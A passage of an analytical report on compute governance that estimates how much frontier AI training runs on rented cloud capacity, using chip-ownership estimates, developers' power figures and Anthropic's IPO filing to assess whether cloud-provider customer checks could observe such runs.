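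It is hard to say how much frontier training either company does. Epoch AI says it doesn't know much about the scale of their internal efforts, which could be large given the size of the parent companies.

### Meta as owner and renter

Meta has no large public cloud. It bought most of its chips for its own use, including the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. But it has also trained models on rented machines. Microsoft said in May 2022 that Meta had used Azure to train OPT-175B, a language model the size of GPT-3. According to the model cards for Llama 2 (July 2023) and the first Llama 3 models (April 2024), Meta did the pretraining, the long first stage that then took most of the compute, on its own clusters. It did some of the fine-tuning, a shorter stage that adjusts the pretrained model's behavior, on other companies' clouds.

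For Llama 3.1, three months later, Meta listed only its own infrastructure. The largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Meta's count, nearly twice the outside estimate for GPT-4. That is well above the level at which Egan and Heim suggested starting customer checks, but no cloud company could have noticed the run. Llama 3.1 is probably the clearest example of a run large enough for their scheme but outside a rule limited to rented capacity, because Meta published both the size of the run and the kind of cluster it used.

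Meta's newer models belong to a family called Muse, which it introduced in April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark*. By September, Meta claimed to have caught up with the leading developers (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits the Muse models to the infrastructure of Prometheus, Meta's own gigawatt-scale cluster. This is good evidence that Meta did much of the work in-house, but weaker evidence that it did all of it there, since a company can credit its flagship site without accounting for every stage of every run.

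In the second half of 2025, Meta agreed to rent computing capacity from Google in a deal that press reports valued at more than $10 billion, from Oracle for about $20 billion, from CoreWeave for up to $14.2 billion and from Nebius for about $3 billion. Epoch AI expects Meta to use much more compute than it owns as such deals take effect.

It is not clear whether Meta trains frontier models on any of the capacity it contracted for in 2025, and no such training run has been confirmed. Bloomberg reported that September that Oracle's machines would be used for both training and running models, but Meta and Oracle were still negotiating then, so the report doesn't show how Meta went on to use them. Meta does not appear to have publicly linked any Muse model to Google, Oracle, CoreWeave or Nebius, and it has plenty of other uses for the chips. Its record with OPT-175B and the early Llama models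 does make it plausible that it would train on rented machines.

If all four suppliers had to check their customers, they would only confirm Meta's identity, which is already known. Their usage records could be more valuable, but each supplier would see only its own share of Meta's usage, and none would see Prometheus. A threshold based on chip-hours would also flag Meta even if it used all its rented chips to rank Instagram posts.

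A supplier would have to classify the work to find out whether Meta was training. Heim and colleagues think this is often possible without reading a customer's code. Frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange data in characteristic patterns and communicate little with the outside internet. In tests on a public dataset, software using such signals distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centers are messier, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a customer to the government.

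### Whether a company can be its own customer

Of the 16 models from independent developers, 12 (75%) were probably trained on rented hyperscaler capacity. Adding just five self-supplied models, the four Gemini models in the table above and Llama 3.1 405B, lowers that share to 12 of 21 (57%). The share trained "at or with" hyperscalers, in Heim and colleagues' phrase, rises to 17 of 21 (81%), because Google and Meta are hyperscalers themselves. The 57% and 81% figures both depend on which versions one counts. The gap between them comes entirely from models with no outside customer, so citing the higher one in support of customer checks counts training runs that the checks can't reach.

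One could conclude from this that internal use needs a different kind of rule, since a cloud provider is unlikely to report or cut off a developer that answers to the same chief executive. A reporting duty on developers, like the one in Executive Order 14110, would be more direct, because it applies whether they rent their chips or own them. Banking is regulated in a similar way, with banks checking their depositors' identities and supervisors examining the banks' own trading.

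Heim and colleagues anticipate part of this when they insist that a company should not escape the duty by labelling its use internal. If the duty applied only to outside customers, a developer could avoid it by buying its supplier, or a cloud company could buy a lab it used to serve. The records would then stop, even though the same people could carry on the same work on the same chips.

This is a good argument for making self-suppliers keep records, but it does less to show that anyone would verify them. In the process Heim and colleagues outline, the provider confirms the customer's identity, asks the customer to declare how it will use the chips, and compares that declaration with automated measurements of the work. If Google is both provider and customer, it checks its own declaration. The measurements could still help an outside inspector, since detailed usage logs are harder to invent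 afterwards than a summary for a regulator. But the inspector would then be doing the verification, and the scheme would in effect require developers to report their use and be audited.

Heim and colleagues propose oversight through cloud providers as a complement to rules for developers, which seems right, though the benefit varies by company. When Anthropic reports a training run, a regulator could compare the report with records from Amazon or Google. For Gemini, no company other than Google would have such records. Meta falls in between because it can decide for each run whether to use its own machines or another company's, and so whether any other company has a record of it.

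## What counts of chips show about owners and users

A count of models doesn't show how large each training run was, and outsiders seldom have the figures to add up the runs' sizes. Chips are easier to count because the companies that sell them report their revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates which companies own the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much capacity five large American developers can use for research, training and inference.

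A chip that Amazon owns and Anthropic rents counts as Amazon's in the ownership data and as Anthropic's in the data on use.

### From chip sales to owners

The ownership estimate starts with Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each part by an estimated price to get a number of chips. It compares the result with Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation.

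Nvidia doesn't publish a list of its buyers, but it tells investors roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from large cloud companies, which was about half for most of 2025. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

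The shares then need adjusting to match Nvidia's statements and each company's spending on equipment. The estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue was raised from 11% to about 13%, because at 11% Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's budget in a year when Meta was building quickly, which seemed unlikely. A small correction is also needed for discounts, since hyperscalers probably pay 5% to 10% less than other buyers, so each dollar buys them 3% to 6% more chips than the market average.

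The method is different for other owners. Google is counted as the owner of all its TPUs, and Amazon of all its Trainium chips. The estimate for xAI comes from the capacity of its data centers. CoreWeave has disclosed enough about its chips and electrical capacity to support an estimate of about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips waiting to be installed. The remaining chips are grouped as "Other," which makes up roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Dozens of smaller neoclouds may own most of that share.

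By Epoch AI's count, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and that all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. CoreWeave, by far the largest neocloud, had about 4%.

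This is fairly good evidence that a few very large companies own most of the chips that anyone could rent. But the 71% includes Meta, which had no cloud business in 2025. Excluding Meta's 2.3 million H100-equivalents, the other four companies held about 60%. Their share may also have stopped rising, since Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

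The owner of a chip isn't always the company that deals with the customer. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. Those chips would be listed under the neocloud in the ownership data, while the customer's contract and account would be with Microsoft. Epoch AI also warns that it assigns ownership without strict legal criteria. It counts Colossus 2 as xAI's, although outside investors own part of it. This approach is reasonable for a study of who controls AI compute, but a regulator couldn't use the data to decide which company has a legal duty to check customers.

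Epoch AI has also revised its estimates after finding errors. It first put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other," which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Correcting this would by itself raise a share of two-thirds to about 70%. A month earlier, Epoch AI (2026) had cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed its volumes. An error that large for one company could easily change the ranking of owners, but only a much larger one would bring the hyperscalers' combined share below half.

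### From electricity to users

Developers rarely say how many chips they use, so estimates of use start from what each company has disclosed. OpenAI has published the electrical power of its data centers, which reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that figure into a number of chips.

The calculation assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation. The mix matters because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt can run about 690 of them. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the peak speed, so a megawatt of GB200s matches about 1,210 H100s. OpenAI's mix averages roughly 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.74 million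 in total.

The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other building systems. If it does, fewer chips would be running than estimated. The model assigns this a 10% probability. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing is 1.64 million chips, which is close to the estimate based on power.

Anthropic has not published a comparable figure, so the estimate for it relies on an internal OpenAI memo, written for investors, that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its rival look small, so the model uses a wider margin of error. It assumes that a little over half of the power ran Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest chips, and gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

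Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 by the newer estimate, and its Mississippi campus held about 200,000. Anthropic was probably the main user of both, though this is less certain for Mississippi. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total above a million for the company is plausible. Its reported cloud bill is harder to reconcile with the memo, which implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, because the bill was only about 42% of OpenAI's for the year. Much of the capacity may have arrived late in the year, or Anthropic may have paid less for it.

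The two labs inside larger companies are harder to measure. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.42 million were installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. That half includes some work for Google's own AI lab, Google DeepMind, because business customers use Gemini through the cloud. The calculation therefore needs DeepMind's share of each half:

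3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

The published median, 1.583 million, differs slightly because it comes from a simulation. Only the even split between cloud and other uses comes from Google. Epoch AI acknowledges that the 35% and 57% are mostly guesswork.

Meta probably had 1.72 million H100-equivalents running. About half went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI lab, and most of the rest to recommender systems. The group that made these estimates calls the split "pretty rough". It adds about 91,000 H100-equivalents for rented capacity, but gives a one-in-four chance that Meta was not yet using any.

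The estimate for SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it) starts with the two Colossus sites near Memphis, which held about 554,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Smaller sites and rented chips add around 61,000.

The range for each developer comes from a simulation that draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The table gives the results for December 2025 in millions of H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI announced them in September 2026.

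| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Where most of its chips come from | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | Rented from cloud companies | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | Google | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | Rented from cloud companies | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | Meta | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
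| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | Its own sites | Capacity of the Colossus sites |

The documentation gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher median, 635,000, and allows a one-in-three chance that an additional part of Colossus 2 was already running.

There appears to be no newer count of chips by owner or by user. The ownership data stops at the end of 2025. The data on use was released on September 3, and a week later the change log in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) listed no updates. In late November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page listed newer sales data but no update to either count.

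The totals are out of date. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, or two-fifths of Google's total at the end of 2025. Broadcom also planned to start selling TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic, so it will no longer be accurate to count every TPU as Google's.

### How much of the labs' capacity was rented

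OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. If all of their capacity counts as rented, and all of the other three labs' capacity as in-house, the medians give:

rented capacity = 1.743 + 1.190 = 2.933 million

total capacity = 2.933 + 1.583 + 0.996 + 0.615 = 6.127 million

rented share = 2.933 ÷ 6.127 ≈ 48%

This share is a new calculation from the published medians, not an Epoch AI result. It is lower than the 57% of models (12 of the 21 counted earlier) that were probably trained on rented hyperscaler capacity. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different years and developers.

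The 48% figure is very uncertain. If OpenAI and Anthropic were at the low ends of their intervals and the other three labs at the high ends, rented capacity would be 2.093 million out of 6.980 million, or 30%. In the opposite case, it would be 3.902 million out of 6.067 million, or 64%.

The rented share would reach 30% or 64% only if five errors all fell in the least favorable direction, so that range isn't a confidence interval. If the errors were independent, a 90% interval would run from roughly 39% to 56%. They probably aren't fully independent, since several of the estimates use the same data on Nvidia's chips, but an error that changes every lab's total by the same proportion wouldn't affect the share. On this evidence, the five labs could have rented either a minority or a majority of their capacity in December 2025.

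Putting each lab entirely in one category makes little difference. Counting Meta's 91,000 rented H100-equivalents and all 61,000 of SpaceXAI's chips outside the Colossus sites as rented would raise the rented share only to about 50%. That figure is probably too high, because SpaceXAI owns some of those other sites.

It is harder to decide how to count the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. The figure for OpenAI probably leaves out the compute that Microsoft used in this way, which may have been equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including it could raise the rented share to about 51%. But OpenAI doesn't control those chips and couldn't have moved them to training. Microsoft's customers were the businesses using the models, so checking them would have revealed nothing about OpenAI's research. The figure for Anthropic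 includes such chips because Anthropic pays for them. They made up about a tenth of its compute in 2025.

The rented share also depends on which developers are counted. Microsoft and Amazon train large models too, and adding their labs would lower the share, assuming they mostly use their own companies' chips. The data also leaves out Chinese developers and smaller Western ones such as Mistral.

The 48% covers capacity rented from any supplier, while the premise concerns only capacity rented from a few hyperscalers. OpenAI's suppliers included CoreWeave, so the hyperscalers' share must have been somewhat smaller than 48%. The premise would hold for the labs' total capacity only if that share were above half.

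The rented share has probably risen since then. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled. If the other three labs' capacity grew as fast as the world's stock, the rented share would reach 55% by the end of the year. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how much capacity those companies have given their labs. Some of Anthropic's growth comes from renting Colossus 1, which turns another developer's in-house chips into rented ones without involving a hyperscaler.

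### Most AI chips do other work

The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the 71% of chips that hyperscalers own should not be read as their share of frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running then, if chips take three months to go from sale to use. The labs' 6.127 million in the table would be 38% of that. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the labs' share would be around half. But a longer delay would also mean that Google's and Meta's labs had fewer chips running, which would lower the share.

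The rest of the world's chips ran systems such as recommenders, less advanced language models, image and video generators, and scientific models. A count of chips by owner doesn't distinguish between these uses, so it would not change if Google moved 100,000 chips from ranking advertisements to training Gemini, or rented them to Anthropic.

Google's chips all appear under one owner, but they have different users. By the estimates above, about 1.6 million of its 3.4 million running H100-equivalents did work related to DeepMind. About 1.1 million served outside customers of Google Cloud, either directly or by running other companies' models. The remaining 700,000 did other work inside Google. If these figures are roughly right, customer checks could apply to about a third of Google's running chips but would miss the larger share that DeepMind used.

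### Why fleet size does not locate a training run

A training run uses only a small part of a large developer's chips. The 32,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days would be 2.7% of the capacity that Anthropic had in December 2025, 1.8% of OpenAI's and 5.2% of SpaceXAI's. By capacity alone, Anthropic could have done 37 such runs at once, but the chips for one run need fast connections between them, and developers usually use a single type. Even so, several of Anthropic's suppliers could have had room for a run of this size. An outsider therefore can't infer from Rainier's large share of the fleet where Anthropic trained a particular Claude model.

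The share of chips that are rented can differ greatly from the share of frontier runs on rented chips. Meta's lab counts as in-house in the 48% calculation because rented chips were probably less than a tenth of its capacity. But 91,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for almost three runs of 10^26 operations at once. If Meta had used its rented chips for its most important run and its own chips for everything else, it would still have counted as in-house.

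Separating research and training from inference would help, and rough figures exist for three of the labs. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, or close to 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on them. DeepMind may have used around a million H100-equivalents, though Epoch AI calls the evidence weak. No similar figures are available for Meta or SpaceXAI, so the rented share of research and training can't be worked out for all five. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that AI developers regularly publish how they allocate their compute. That would improve these estimates but wouldn't show where each run took place unless developers also broke the figures down by supplier.

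Anthropic has since disclosed that many frontier runs are smaller than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic had clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning. The largest models, such as Claude Fable 5, may well have been exceptions that went above 10^26.

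The statement comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, so it is much better evidence than an outside estimate. But it applies only to Anthropic, and other developers may train less efficiently. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, so the run probably used well over 10^26 operations unless it was very short.

More firms could host training runs if the runs were smaller. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers' models start at 10^25 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on comments by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish. A run of that size would take 3,200 H100s for 90 days, less than 0.3% of Anthropic's capacity in December 2025. Mistral used about as many chips for Mistral Large 3. CoreWeave's fleet could host more than 200 such runs at once, and much smaller neoclouds could host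 one. The size of the final run therefore no longer rules out Anthropic having trained models at small suppliers, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic has done so.

The disclosure matters less for the scheme Egan and Heim proposed, which counts a customer's total computing use rather than the size of each run. With chips running at 40% of peak performance, even a supplier providing a twentieth of Anthropic's December 2025 capacity would have seen Anthropic pass 10^26 operations in under two months, however small each Claude model was.

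## What AI developers' accounts show about renting

The estimate that five American labs rented about 48% of their capacity assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. For Anthropic, this assumption can now be checked against the company's accounts. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26. It amended the filing on November 2 and November 10.

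### Why a filing is better evidence than a launch post

A company risks more by making mistakes in a registration statement than by leaving a supplier out of a launch post. Once the statement takes effect, people who buy the shares can sue the company over false statements or important omissions, and its directors and underwriters may also be liable. Auditors also examine part of the accounts. Anthropic's auditors covered 2023 to 2025 but not the 2026 figures, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The SEC reviews registration statements but does not vouch for them, and the cover page of Anthropic's states that the agency has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

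The threat of lawsuits also pushes companies to admit weaknesses. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own computing needs first. Anthropic adds that these suppliers may "gain insight" into how much compute it requires. This is a commercial worry for Anthropic, but it supports the KYC proposals, which depend on cloud companies being able to see how much compute their customers use.

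Developers account differently for buying computing power, leasing it and paying for it as a service, which are roughly like buying a car, leasing one and taking taxis. Chips that a developer buys count as property and equipment, and the developer spreads their cost over the years it expects them to last. In a lease, another company owns the chips or the building, but the developer controls those particular chips or that building for an agreed period. The lease goes on the developer's balance sheet only when the equipment is ready to use. Until then, the developer lists the promised payments in the notes to its accounts, as leases that have not begun. Under a service contract, the developer pays for computing and the supplier generally decides which machines will provide it. Any minimum payment the developer has promised is a purchase commitment.

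These categories don't show whether the developer or the cloud company operates the machines. A cloud company could reserve a whole building for one developer and run every machine in it, and the contract might still count as a lease.

### What Anthropic bought and what it rented

Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense for the same six months was $8.945 billion, about 19 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

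Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. At that price, Anthropic's $482 million would pay for about 13 megawatts, even if none of it went to offices or laptops. That is less than 1% of the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI estimated Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Equipment from earlier years would probably add little, since Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2023 was $433 million. The evidence that Anthropic rents its compute is therefore very strong.

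Anthropic's compute bill was about $7.4 billion in 2025, or 160% of revenue. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that it rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.86 billion in the third, which was more than in all of 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly than Anthropic's, at about threefold a year.

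About half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic said this compute currently costs much more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The $5.0 billion therefore bought less than half of the quarter's computing power, but still a great deal. Anthropic normally arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, which would give a supplier plenty of time to check who the customer is. But the short-term deals show that a developer can also add capacity quickly if it is willing to pay, so a regulator that updated its list of suppliers once a year could miss some suppliers.

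The filing gives some idea of how Anthropic used what it rented, which the chip counts do not. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $2.4 billion as the cost of serving customers, which is 27% of the bill and leaves up to $6.5 billion for research. The same article puts research computing at $9.7 billion, which can't be right because it is more than the whole bill. That figure may be the full research budget, including salaries.

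This split matters because a developer could rent chips to serve its customers and train its models on chips it owns. Anthropic owned too little equipment to do that, and most of its compute spending went to research.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports have put Anthropic's future obligations at between $475 billion and $900.9 billion. Kahn's figure of $475 billion covers only contracts with cloud suppliers, and adding chip leases brings it to as much as $750 billion. Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion consists of $417 billion of commitments and $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU computing from 2028 to 2031. Anthropic leaves the TPU computing out of its own table of obligations.

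Forlini also writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of deals on December 31, 2025, but appears to have confused a balance sheet date with a contract date. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun. It signed its current contracts with Google and Amazon in March and April 2026.

By June 30, 2026, purchase commitments had reached $265.6 billion, and leases that had not begun had reached $321.4 billion. Agreements after that date added about $245 billion. These amounts total $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap. That may be why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total in the October version at roughly $800 billion.

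Anthropic left its own total blank in October, then gave $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10. The later figure is the best one to use. It includes purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Only about half, $451.6 billion, relates to the period before the end of 2030, and the rest runs to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Much of the total is therefore for data centers for models that are many years away.

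The next table divides the November 2 total by supplier. The amounts for the three clouds come from Sean, and the amount for SpaceX, xAI's owner, comes from Forlini. Parekh (2026) gives the figure for Nscale and Lambda in *AI*, a newsletter post about a draft of the filing, and the figure for TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom in a later post.

| Supplier | Promised payments | Kind of supplier |
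|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Hyperscaler |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Hyperscaler |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Hyperscaler |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Owner of another AI developer |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Neoclouds |
| TPU leases through Broadcom | About $161 billion | Chip leases |
| Everything else, by subtraction | About $250 billion | Mixed or unknown |

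The last row is approximate because some of the other amounts are minimums and some are maximums, but the amounts for the four largest suppliers match the total that Kahn reports. Google's commitment was $114.5 billion in the October filing, and adding the amounts for Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX gives $389.9 billion.

The three hyperscalers account for $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total. If all the extra TPU computing for 2028 to 2031 comes from Google, their share rises to about 40%. Their share is also higher on a yearly basis. Spread evenly over their terms, the three contracts are worth about $34 billion a year, just under half of the $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30. That probably overstates their share of the first year, since suppliers tend to deliver such capacity in stages and Microsoft's contract only began in November. But Anthropic may spend more than the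 minimums.

Dollars are also an imperfect measure of computing power, because a cloud contract usually covers chips, building, electricity and staff, while a chip lease covers only the chips. Even so, Anthropic's shift away from the hyperscalers is fairly clear. At the end of 2025, it got most of its capacity from Amazon and Google, but it has since promised more money to other suppliers and lessors than to the hyperscalers.

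Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the difference if it spends less than the minimum. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver. Williams (2026) argues in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's annual revenue needs to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for its compute spending to pay off. If revenue falls well short, Anthropic may have to renegotiate, and the mix of suppliers could change again.

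Contracts this large could make providers less willing to enforce rules against their customers, which is one of the roles Heim and colleagues give them. The minimum that Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon equals about 19% of the revenue that Amazon's cloud business has under contract but has not yet earned. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic. A cloud company would presumably obey a legal order to cut off such a customer, but it would have strong financial reasons to interpret a vague warning sign in the customer's favor and to avoid cutting the customer off on its own initiative.

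### Leased chips and unnamed training runs

One of Anthropic's chip leases shows how many companies can be involved in supplying a developer's machines. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company set up to buy the racks of chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Other companies are building data centers at five sites to house the chips. At one site, Lake Mariner, companies sponsored by the data center developer TeraWulf own the buildings and rent them to Fluidstack, a young infrastructure company that provides the space and operating services to Anthropic.

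Google designed the chips and has agreed to cover some of the rent if Fluidstack stops paying. Broadcom has made a similar promise to the lenders who financed the chips. Broadcom also supports Anthropic's rent payments through $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, at 9% interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

Under the definition used here, this capacity is rented, because a separate company owns the chips. But a duty to check customers would produce very different information depending on which company had the duty. AI XPV Platform knows who the tenant is and how many racks there are, but probably nothing about how they are used. Fluidstack operates the racks, so it is better placed to measure use and cut off access. Google would have no reason to keep usage records for Lake Mariner, even though the project depends on both its chips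 and its credit.

If Anthropic leased the chips but ran them itself, as xAI may do at Colossus 2, it would make more sense to count them as in-house capacity when assessing customer checks. Anthropic's accounts would still show a lease, so accounts can overstate how much capacity these checks could usefully monitor.

The accounts also do not show which supplier's chips were used for a particular training run. Forlini reports that Anthropic uses its own software to distribute work among suppliers and four families of chips. A large payment to Google could therefore have funded training, experiments or serving customers. A final training run can also be a very small part of a developer's computing bill. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100-hour, the 70 million chip-hours needed for 10^26 operations would cost $140 million, about 2% of what Anthropic could have spent on research computing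 in the first half of 2026.

### OpenAI's finances before a public filing

OpenAI has also prepared to sell shares, and it submitted a confidential draft IPO filing to the SEC in June 2026, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports. No public version appears to have followed, and in late October Parekh wrote that the share sale was expected in 2027. So there are no audited public figures for how much equipment OpenAI owns or leases.

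OpenAI's reported spending indirectly supports the view that it rented nearly everything it used. The estimate of its chips based on its 2025 cloud spending was only 6% below the one based on electrical power, a gap smaller than the likely error in either. If OpenAI had owned a large share of its chips, the spending estimate should have been much lower, because those chips wouldn't appear in its cloud bills. A line for property and equipment in its accounts would be firmer evidence.

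OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year. If its fourth-quarter spending only matches the third quarter's, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, and OpenAI's will be about 1.7 times as much.

Their long-term obligations are harder to compare. In September, Parekh put OpenAI's at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion. Two months later, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion. The increase came partly from new contracts and probably also from a broader definition. OpenAI's total might change just as much once its accountants have to sort it into purchase commitments and leases.

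### The suppliers in 2023 and 2026

The next table lists where the main independent developers and Meta got their computing power. The 2023 column relies partly on documents from 2024 that describe slightly earlier work. The 2026 column includes contracts for capacity that suppliers may not have delivered yet, and it may omit smaller suppliers.

| Developer | Around 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
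| OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft, Oracle, Google, Amazon, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda, Fluidstack |
| xAI | Oracle | Mostly its own sites, with some leased chips |
| Mistral | CoreWeave, Scaleway | Host of its December 2025 model not named |
| Meta | Its own clusters, with other clouds for some fine-tuning | Its own clusters, with contracts at Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius |

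OpenAI and Anthropic had three known suppliers between them in 2023, all hyperscalers. They now have at least nine, and five of them are not hyperscalers (CoreWeave, SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda and Fluidstack). Nine is still a small number for a government to find and regulate, so the claim that few firms supply frontier developers is still reasonably accurate. Sharing information among them is harder, because nine companies form 36 pairs that might need to compare records, up from three pairs in 2023.

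Anthropic and OpenAI are too large for customer checks to miss, so their renting from more companies mainly makes it harder to work out what they are doing. To find Anthropic's total compute use, a regulator could have asked two companies in 2023 but would now have to ask at least eight.

If a rule written in 2023 had named OpenAI's and Anthropic's suppliers, it would have listed only Microsoft, Amazon and Google. By November 2026, those three companies accounted for less than a third of what Anthropic had promised to pay for computing.

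## What suppliers' accounts show about neoclouds and SpaceX

Much of what Anthropic has promised to pay is for computing power that suppliers have not yet delivered. Those suppliers also report what they earn now, some of them every quarter, and their accounts help show how far developers had actually moved away from the hyperscalers by late 2026.

### CoreWeave's capacity and customers

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had more than 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September 2026 and more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) gives about 590 megawatts running a year earlier, so the company's running capacity nearly tripled. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow about as fast in 2026, so CoreWeave's share of that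 stock, about 4% at the end of 2025, has probably not changed much. It may have risen a little because newer chips do more work per megawatt.

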